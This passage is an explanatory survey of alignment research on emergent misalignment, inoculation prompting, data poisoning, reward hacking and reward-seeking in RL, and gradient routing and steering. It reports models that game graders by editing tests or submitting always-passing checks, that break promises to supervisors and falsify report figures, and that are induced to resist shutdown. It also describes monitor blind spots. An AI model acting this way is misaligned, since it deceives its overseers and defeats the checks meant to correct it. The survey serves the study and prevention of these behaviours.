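Dubiński and colleagues investigated this possibility for three common remedies. The first was to mix harmless data with the bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, and its misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they added a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

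The two-parameter model behaves the same way. Adding ordinary requests with target 0 forces g to 0 and c to 1, so the general tendency disappears but the tendency on coding requests remains.

The second remedy, training on harmless data afterwards, was more effective in these tests. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0.41% with the coding cue and about a tenth of that without it. A cue also changed the result of the original educational control, which showed that the stated purpose had not protected GPT-4.1 completely. When the researchers phrased the test questions like the educational requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

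Inoculation left larger gaps. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all to questions in a distinctive format. Models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had that format. The researchers inoculated other models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in many runs.

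A different inoculation prompt worked much better in the same experiment, so the wording matters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that the behaviour was more likely to return when a prompt produced activations similar to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and that wording alone is an incomplete guide to which prompts will trigger it.

Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers. With the inoculation prompt present, misalignment was 11.6% if the model had written the answers itself and 21.6% if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment, but neither change eliminated it. They did not test Anthropic's training process,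 so it is uncertain how much misalignment remains there.

Adding clean data can make a hidden trigger stronger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. When given that prompt at test time, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like the untrained model. Adding clean examples without the prompt, so that reward hacking made up only 20% of the data, raised the rate to 16%. The rate under an ordinary system prompt did not change.

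Their explanation is that the task and the prompt always occur together in the bad data, so the model mostly associates the behaviour with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the prompt prevents this, and the model associates the behaviour with the prompt instead. Suppose the model's tendency to show the behaviour is 3k + p, where k is the weight for the task and p is the weight for the prompt, and the bad data trains this tendency to equal 1. The smallest solution, measured by k² + p², is k = 0.3 and p = 0.1. Clean examples require 3k = 0, so p must rise to 1. On an unrelated task with the same prompt, the tendency is just p, so it increases tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.

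Several researchers have proposed fixes. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* suggests consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without added text in the prompt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* recommends against attaching the same inoculation prompt to every example. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven experimental set-ups and argues that part of inoculation prompting's apparent benefit can come from testing with prompts that differ from those in training. That criticism is persuasive, because a behaviour can seem to disappear when any cue present throughout training is absent from the test.

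Dubiński and colleagues think the three remedies may still be useful because they often reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present. Developers who use inoculation should test their models with the inoculation prompt, its opposite and prompts that resemble the training data.

### Predicting side effects before training

Such effects are hard to predict, even for experts. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that specialists surveyed before the result was revealed failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ordinary training data can also have unexpected effects. Anthropic linked increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset meant to teach business skills, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

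To study prediction on a larger scale, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built a program that searches for harmless-looking datasets with unexpected effects (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). The program looks for data that resemble ordinary training data but produce a chosen behaviour that language models would struggle to predict from the data. It found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending drunk driving. One set of everyday questions and answers made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

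The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also produced the chosen behaviour in all five other models tested. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained the same model again.

They then asked machine learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so random guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the participants scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

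The stricter scores are more informative because they give less credit for a common guess. They suggest that AI systems can already help screen training data, although larger models were not always better. But the task was easier than the one developers usually face, because the correct behaviour was always on a list of eight. When models had to suggest four possible side effects without a list, they completely missed the target behaviour for 19% of the collection.

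Other methods examine a model's activations instead of asking for a judgement. Persona vectors can flag data likely to strengthen a trait, and Li and colleagues' distance measure indicates which prompts a bad dataset will affect most. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) estimates the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning. It detected a hidden preference for pandas but greatly underestimated it, predicting a rate of 23.2% when the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Searches for suspicious words or meanings predicted 0%. For another model, estimating the rate took less than a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

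Developers also need to predict the effects of the complete mixture of training data. Clarke and colleagues' bad examples had almost no effect until they were mixed with clean data, so testing each dataset separately would not have revealed the problem.

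## How reinforcement learning makes some traits more common

A developer can screen fine-tuning data for likely side effects before a run, but can't screen the responses used in reinforcement learning (RL) beforehand because the model produces them during the run. A grader, which may be a set of software tests, a checking program or another model, scores them as training proceeds. A trait tends to become more common if responses that show it score higher on average, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. How quickly it spreads also depends on how common it was at the start.

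### A choice between two ways of working

Suppose a model shows a trait in a share p of its responses, and those responses earn Δr more reward on average than the others. If the others earn r₀, the expected reward is r₀ + pΔr. Let z = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of the trait, and suppose training adjusts z directly. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to z is then

p(1 − p)Δr

With Δr = 0.2, the gradient is 0.00198 at p = 0.01 and 0.05 at p = 0.5, about 25 times larger. It includes the factor p because training can reinforce a trait only if some responses show it, and the factor 1 − p because those responses must be compared with ones that lack the trait.

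With a learning rate of 1, this trait takes about 475 updates to go from 1% of responses to 10%, and only 66 more to reach 50%. Halfway through those 541 updates, it appears in 2% of responses, so a developer who checked then might conclude that the trait was not becoming more common. A trait that started at 0.1% would first need about 4,500 updates to reach 1%.

Chance also affects which traits become more common, because in practice training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. In groups of eight, the size used for Instella-MoE, a trait that has a 1% chance of appearing in each response is missing from all eight about 92% of the time, and those groups provide no evidence about whether the trait increases reward.

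### Habits that earn the same reward

A model usually has more than two ways to respond. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied a toy model with three possible actions, whose probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃ come from a softmax over three adjustable scores. The expected update to each action's score is proportional to

πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the action's reward and r̄ is the current average reward. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the action's advantage. With only two actions, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)Δr.

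Suppose a model chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Actions 1 and 2 succeed and earn a reward of 1, while action 3 fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so both successful actions have an advantage of 0.7. But the updates to their scores are 0.14 and 0.07, because the model takes action 1 twice as often. The gap between their scores therefore widens, which makes the next updates more unequal. Geodesic proves that the ratio of action 1's probability to action 2's keeps rising throughout training, a pattern it calls "rich-get-richer".

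RL can amplify a habit that has no effect on the score. In one of Geodesic's examples, a model completes coding tasks in either a happy or a distressed state, and the grader scores only the code. When two such habits start out equally common, the samples drawn in the first few updates can determine which one becomes dominant. Geodesic's simulated runs diverged more with small batches and a high learning rate, so two runs from the same checkpoint could end with different habits but nearly the same score.

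The result depends on how the toy model represents its choices. In the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, each type grows according to its advantage alone, so two equally successful types keep the same ratio. Nobody knows which description fits a large language model better. Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove what happens in language models, and proposes an experiment that could help answer the question. A developer would give a model a harmless quirk, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, in varying shares of its responses, and measure how common the quirk was after RL.

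The starting point also matters when the rewards differ. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly and can also cheat in a way that always works. An honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, cheating earns 1 and failure earns 0. Suppose the model starts with 20% honest attempts, 2% cheating and 78% failures. The average reward is 0.18, and the updates are 0.124 for honest attempts and 0.016 for cheating, so the model mostly learns to make honest attempts. Later, it might make honest attempts 95% of the time and cheat 5% of the time. The average reward is then 0.81, so honest attempts earn less than average and cheating becomes more common.

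In this model, enough training always leads to cheating, however rare it was at the start. A developer can delay this by making cheating rarer before RL begins, and may be able to stop the run before it happens, but she can only prevent it by changing the rewards. Even an AI model that would be safe on average can sample the cheating solution by chance early in a run and then learn it.

### Why varied training may favour general habits

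Developers train models on many kinds of task at once, and an update made for one kind can change behaviour on another. The approximation used for training data attribution also works here. If q is how often a trait appears and J_k is the expected reward in environment k, then after a small step of gradient ascent on the average reward of K environments,

change in q ≈ (η/K) Σₖ ∇q · ∇J_k

Each term is one environment's contribution. A coding environment makes flattery more common if the parameter changes that raise its reward also tend to increase flattery, even if none of its tasks involve flattery.

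Reinforcement learning across many environments favours habits that work in many of them. Suppose 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments. In each environment, the model could learn a trick that works only there or a general habit that works in all of them. The model initially uses each trick and the general habit 1% of the time, and each earns an extra 0.2 reward. Each trick gets only ten updates, so its frequency hardly changes. If every update to the general habit carries over fully to the other environments, the habit gets all 1,000 updates and reaches 50% after about 541. With a single environment, the trick and the habit would each get 1,000 updates.

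Working out what a grader rewards is one habit that could be this general. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, presents a more detailed toy model of when training would make this habit dominant. It divides responses into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not, and tracks three kinds of quantity. The skill gap is how much better the model being trained initially scores when it reasons about reward. Learnability is how quickly each way of working improves with use. Transfer is how far a change in one environment carries over to others.

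In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant over local skills because it starts with a higher score and they improve too slowly to catch up, or because it improves faster from an equal start. Adding environments makes both improve faster, in proportion to how well each transfers. If reasoning about reward has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as the local skills, more varied training favours it. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line relating its initial frequency to the number of environments needed is nearly straight, and it remained so in simulations with environments of unequal difficulty and similarity.

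The model assumes that both ways of working could eventually reach a perfect score, and that practice at one does not improve the other. The essay calls the second assumption unrealistic, since an AI that gets better at programming will write better code whatever its reasons. Commenters added that the model leaves out the drawbacks of skills. If reasoning about reward helps only an AI that already has the local skill, training might improve the local skill further instead. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour useful general skills as much as unwanted ones.

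The effect also depends heavily on how much an update in one environment transfers to the others. In the example with 100 environments, if an update has only a tenth as much effect in the other environments, the general habit gets the equivalent of 109 updates in each environment instead of 1,000, and remains rare.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring such effects. TSD quantifies the "training pressures" that make a trait more or less common during RL, and the team checked it on several RL pipelines and models. Like the earlier essay, the paper predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Its prediction assumes a fixed amount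 of compute, so it concerns how a developer spreads her training over tasks rather than how much training she does.

With TSD, developers could measure which pressure is making a trait more common instead of arguing about it. If flattery is spreading, for example, the grader may prefer flattering answers, or flattery may be spilling over from a task where agreeing with the user helps. Correcting the grader would solve the first problem but do little about the second. However, developers can only measure what makes a trait more common if they can recognise it in a response, and reward-seeking is hard to recognise.

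### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is defined by a model's behavior and reward-seeking by its motive, so a model can hack its reward without seeking it. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined an agent that earns reward for a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and forces the user to exercise without end. The agent could hack its reward in this way without representing that reward at all. The same could be true of a coding model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip".

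Reward-seeking can also produce the behaviour developers want. A model might reason that its grader values honesty and then answer honestly. Its scores would match those of a model that was honest for other reasons, until it met a situation where it did not expect honesty to be rewarded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acting to satisfy a grader, taken from checkpoints (versions of the model saved during RL). When a user asked for an odd number but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, the model gave an even number. In another case, the model found a grading script that checked for an irrelevant piece of code, and added that code to its program. The researchers chose these cases because they were striking. Across the tests they had designed to provoke such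 behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

A model can act on information about its grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic also steered Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's findings because it shows that the representation had an effect.

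Højmark and colleagues define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does. "Belief" here means stored information that the model uses when it acts. The definition covers both a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its parameters.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

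If a researcher writes in the prompt that the grader likes a certain style of code, a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one trial, a model followed the user's preference instead of the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead put the information into the model's parameters. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, set in an imaginary world where the grader has a particular preference. They then fine-tuned the model under study on those documents with the ordinary next-token loss. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model has no example of compliance to copy.

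An early version of the method failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. A model whose goal is to help users might likewise infer that users share the grader's preferences. To prevent this inference, the final method teaches the model that two authorities want opposite things.

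For each comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model. One learned that the grader G prefers style f and the developer D prefers the alternative, written ¬f, and the other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the developer. If the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted the rates to log-odds, because differences in percentage points can hide an effect when the model already uses a style nearly always or almost never.

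The experiments used three pairs of coding styles with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They also tested users and the invented European law as authorities in place of the developer. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, half about each authority.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader, and they found that it had moved in the right direction. This explanation is plausible, but it means the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for judging one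 alone.

### The o3 result

The main study used four checkpoints from the RL run that gave o3 its capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, style and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over those tasks, the models sided with the grader more as RL went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents of any kind, all the gaps should have widened. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

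The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint, the first broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one selected transcript, the late model wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

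The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards task completion changed little. Most of the gap arose because the model became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A developer can evidently make such a model behave honestly by rewarding honesty, but the model may stay honest only while it expects the reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

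Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, which had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that trick. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

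### The attempt on Olmo 3

Few outsiders can study o3's checkpoints, but the developers of Olmo 3 published versions of their model from before and after RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the contrastive method to these versions as part of an AI safety training course and did not find the effect. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.)

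The two results are compatible because the models differ in ways that could matter. OpenAI trained o3 to be a leading model, using much more RL than an open research project could afford. If *Physics of RL* is right, reward-seeking takes over only when it is common enough at the start and the training is varied enough, and Olmo 3 may not have met those conditions. Olmo 3 may also have learned less about how AI companies grade their systems, which would give it less information to reason with.

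The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could be due to a poor set-up. Even in their experiments, models that could recall the invented facts when asked directly often failed to use them in a task. vigji published adapters (small sets of added weights), whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of the o3 checkpoints. But that difference can't be the whole explanation, because they also used adapters for gpt-oss-120b and found large effects.

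A useful control would be an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader. If the same documents shifted that model but not the ordinary one, the null result would be good evidence that Olmo's RL did not produce much reward-seeking. The evidence that reward-seeking increases during ordinary RL comes from one run of one model. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that every RL run has this effect, but not a reason to dismiss the increase in o3.

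### Rewarding good traits directly

If RL can make bad traits more common, developers can also try to use it on good ones, as OpenAI did in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh et al., 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), describes a set of invented conversations covering 12 fields, including medicine, education and law, and 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning with risks in mind. In one conversation, a user writing about curcumin as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical study that the model had mentioned. A good answer admits that the model can't verify the study and withdraws the claim, while a bad one supplies another plausible reference.

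OpenAI trained one model on a mix of ordinary RL data (95%) and these conversations (5%). It trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of compute. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that adding the conversations improved the model's results on several tests of alignment.

The two-way example helps explain how 5% of the data could be enough. Suppose truthfulness raises the reward by 0.5 in those conversations and makes no difference elsewhere. Its average advantage over all the data is then 0.025, which is small but always in the same direction. If truthfulness also lowered the reward by 0.03 in the other 95%, for example because a confident guess sometimes passes a check, its average advantage would be −0.0035 and it would become rarer. This assumes that the model uses one general habit everywhere, but it could instead learn to be truthful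 only in conversations that resemble the special data.

OpenAI has not released its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and used it to train open models. Their runs were short, at 100 updates, and each update used 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. They reproduced the main results for GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved on general alignment tests and in fields not covered by its trait training, and it was harder to corrupt with a prompt that assigned it a bad character.

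The results for two other models, from the Nemotron and Inkling families, were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their invented conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Better data would help if the first explanation is right, while harder tests would be needed to show any benefit if the second is. For now, a developer cannot assume that a training method that worked on one model will work on another.

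Neither the original results nor the replication establishes why the models improved. RL with a grader that scores truthfulness could make a model more truthful, or better at working out what such graders reward. Testing the model in new fields does not distinguish these explanations, since a reward-seeking model might predict a similar grader there. A researcher could try to distinguish them with the contrastive method, by teaching the trained model that its grader now rewards confident answers while users still want truthful ones, then testing whether its answers stay truthful.

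Other researchers try to make cheating less common instead. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) describes a study of a promising technique that discourages cheating by changing how developers train models.

### Forecasting reward hacking

A developer who could predict reward hacking could stop the run and correct the grader. Abahana and colleagues' predictor has a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one 82% of the time, but this figure does not determine how many of its alarms would be false. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that 10% of harmless cases raise an alarm. The predictor would then catch about half of the harmful cases. If 5% of cases lead to reward hacking, 1,000 cases would produce about 25 correct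 alarms and 95 false ones, and 25 harmful cases would go unnoticed. This would be useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first, but not for stopping expensive runs automatically.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that the contrastive gap could provide another warning. If a model suddenly starts siding with the grader over its developers, the grader may be rewarding something that the model represents as contrary to the developers' wishes. They have not tested this during a training run. The check would also require fine-tuning at least two extra copies of the model at every checkpoint, so a developer would probably use it less often than signals that training already produces.

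### Whether reward can target motives

A grader scores what a model does, but developers also care why the model did it, because the reason affects what it will do in other situations. Researchers in this field usually mean something modest by "motive". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends the term "cognitive patterns", which implies nothing about feelings and refers to computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken.

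In Geodesic's version of this idea, a model has several motives m, each of which leads to action a with probability P(a|m). RL then acts on a motive as if it had the reward

R(m) = Σₐ P(a|m) r(a)

If a model completes 90% of its training tasks whether it acts on an honest motive or a reward-seeking one, and each completed task earns a reward of 1, both motives earn 0.9 on average. The reward therefore can't favour either motive, and the one that was more common at the start grows faster, by the same arithmetic as before. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of these motives improved identically on the training tasks but behaved differently on new ones.

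One remedy is to add tasks on which the two motives lead to different actions. If they differ on 1% of tasks, and on those the honest motive earns a reward of 1 while the other earns nothing, the honest motive has an average advantage of 0.01 and becomes dominant with enough training. This works for a fixed bad habit, such as always trusting the longest answer, but much less well for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preference on the new tasks will earn the reward there too. Højmark and colleagues expect that training against such a model's misbehaviour may only correct its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting.

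Geodesic points out that a model with a hidden agenda will sometimes act on it during training and lose reward. This gives some reason for optimism, because even a small difference in reward, repeated over many updates, could shift a model towards honest motives that started out less common. But the argument depends on the grader catching these lapses.

Developers can also influence motives before grading begins. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the reward function evaluates only the motives a model tries. This is consistent with the two-way formula, in which a motive with p near zero hardly changes however well it would score. Developers therefore have a reason to use pretraining and supervised fine-tuning to make good motives common before RL starts. In experiments that Geodesic cites, Barzdukas and colleagues built starting models with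 known mixtures of behaviours, and RL changed those mixtures much as the toy model predicts. Because the mixtures were artificial, the results only modestly support claims about ordinary models.

*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes another approach, inoculation prompting, as a way to change which motive training reinforces. Giving a model permission to reward-hack should reinforce following instructions instead of seeking reward, but Puria argues that researchers cannot yet predict whether it will do so or only make reward-seeking depend on a cue.

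The same uncertainty affects proposals to remove information about graders from a model's training data. Puria supports removing details of particular tests and RL environments, because a model that does not recognise an environment is less able to exploit it. Removing general knowledge about grading could backfire. Current models tend to satisfy the literal criteria of automated graders, but seem to pay more attention to what people mean when a person is judging. They can make this distinction only if they can tell which kind of judge they face. A model that knew less about automated graders might learn to follow everyone's instructions literally, including its users', and ignore what they intend. Puria considers this outcome possible, but not the most likely.

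## Changing parameter updates and activations directly

A reward makes some responses more common, but the update rule determines which parameters change. Developers can restrict those changes, or instead alter the model's activations while it runs. To do either, they need to know where in the network an ability or trait is, or decide before training where it should go.

### Limiting which parameters learn

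Gradient routing takes the second route. During training, it multiplies each parameter's gradient by a mask that depends on the example z:

θⱼ(t+1) = θⱼ(t) − η mⱼ(z) ∂L(z)/∂θⱼ

Example z updates parameter j as usual if the mask mⱼ(z) is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the mask is 0. A developer can reserve some parameters for biology and let examples labelled as biology update only those. Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training should then remove the model's ability in biology.

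Suppose a model's skill at biology is g + c, where g is an ordinary parameter and c is reserved for biology. As in the earlier two-parameter model, training without a mask raises both from 0 to 0.5, so deleting c leaves half the skill. If a mask stops biology examples from updating g, c rises to 1, and deleting it removes all of the skill.

The method has another advantage when labels are missing. If half the biology examples are unlabelled and mixed evenly with the rest, the labelled ones raise only c and the unlabelled ones raise both parameters equally, so training ends with g at one third and c at two thirds. This effect is called absorption: c, the reserved parameter, also reduces the error on unlabelled examples, which leaves less for g to learn. A data filter would discard only the labelled half, and the model would learn the full skill from the other half.

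Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and tested it on language models with up to 0.7 billion parameters. In the largest model, they routed the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first damaged predictions of ordinary text more than predictions of biology text. They then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage and tried to restore its biology knowledge using two documents. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the neurons had also absorbed related knowledge.

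Later versions work better. The original masks blocked gradients passing back through chosen activations, which also disturbed other updates. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the parameters' gradients instead, as in the formula above. They also switched off the reserved parameters while training on some of the ordinary text, so that the model learned to work without them. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology.

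An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to bring the loss back to that of an ordinary model, compared with 85 million after filtering out the biology articles and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. Training this way took about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that the remaining parameters learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as they would from one million in ordinary training.

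In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. A company could then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of data filtering.

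When only half the data was labelled, switching off the modules was more effective than filtering. With the modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, while the figure for a filtered model was 85%. The 60% is high probably because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would last through post-training.

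### Routing reward hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking. Its method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete after training. When a monitor flags a response as a hack, the response updates only the second set, at double strength. Other responses update both. The monitor never changes the reward, so it adds no pressure toward hacks that it misses.

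They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which the model submits a solution together with the test that checks it. The monitor could detect only one method of cheating, which was to submit a test that always passes. Without a safeguard, the model cheated this way in most responses. When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model stopped doing so but cheated in another way about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, it used the detectable method in up to 38% of responses during training. Deleting the second set of neurons then lowered cheating of all kinds to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training. The finished model also solved more problems honestly than the starting model.

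Part of the explanation is that a model already earning full reward from one trick gains little by finding another, so the other tricks have almost no advantage, in the previous section's sense. This can't explain some smaller experiments, in which models used undetectable hacks throughout training and the deletion still removed those hacks. Absorption could explain these results, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it there.

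GRAFT has to let the model cheat during training, which can leave too few honest attempts for the model to learn from. In one variant, the model cheated so consistently that it never learned the task, and a penalty worked slightly better. When only half the prompts in the arithmetic game allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. The researchers chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and simple monitors with one clear blind spot. They did not test AI judges, which companies are more likely to use and which may make less regular mistakes.

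The largest test used supervised fine-tuning on a 32-billion-parameter model. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. GRAFT removed the cheating behavior thoroughly in this test, though each method had only one training run. A model that cannot follow such an instruction may be less useful to people who want to test their own software for loopholes.

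### Steering vectors

Steering leaves the parameters unchanged. A researcher runs the model under two contrasting conditions, such as flattering and neutral responses, and records the activations at one layer. As in the experiments on subliminal learning, the steering vector v is the first average minus the second. While the model is in use, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h:

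h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. For example, if the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (3, −1). With α = −0.5, an activation list of (4, 2) becomes (2.5, 2.5). Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, a practical advantage over fine-tuning.

Steering and training are more closely related than they look. One gradient step on a set of examples changes the parameters slightly, and so changes the activations on a new prompt by approximately

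Δh(x) ≈ −η ∇h(x) · ∇L

where ∇L is the average gradient over the examples. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, calculate this change and add it to the activations without updating the model. One version runs the model twice, with its ordinary parameters and with very slightly shifted ones, and scales up the difference. It steered about as well as other methods, or better, with 10 to 50 times fewer examples. They also prove that the difference between averages is a special case of their calculation, if every example influences the new prompt equally. That assumption is crude, but it helps explain why such a simple vector works at all.

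### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the steps for flattery and hallucination (making up facts). The model answers the same questions under some system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. After filtering the answers, the researchers average the activations separately for answers that show the trait and answers that do not, then subtract one average from the other at every layer.

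The first use is to watch for a change of trait. A developer measures how far an activation list extends along the vector:

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

In the example above, steering lowered the reading from 3.2 to 1.6. If the average reading on a fixed set of prompts rises from one checkpoint to the next, the model may be becoming more flattering.

Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data. For each prompt, they compare the reading for the dataset's answer with the reading for the model's own answer. If the dataset's answers have much higher readings, training on them will probably strengthen the trait. The comparison requires generating an answer to every prompt, but no training run.

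The third use, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector already induces the trait during training, so the parameters learn less of it from the data, as in inoculation prompting. All three uses require someone to name the trait beforehand.

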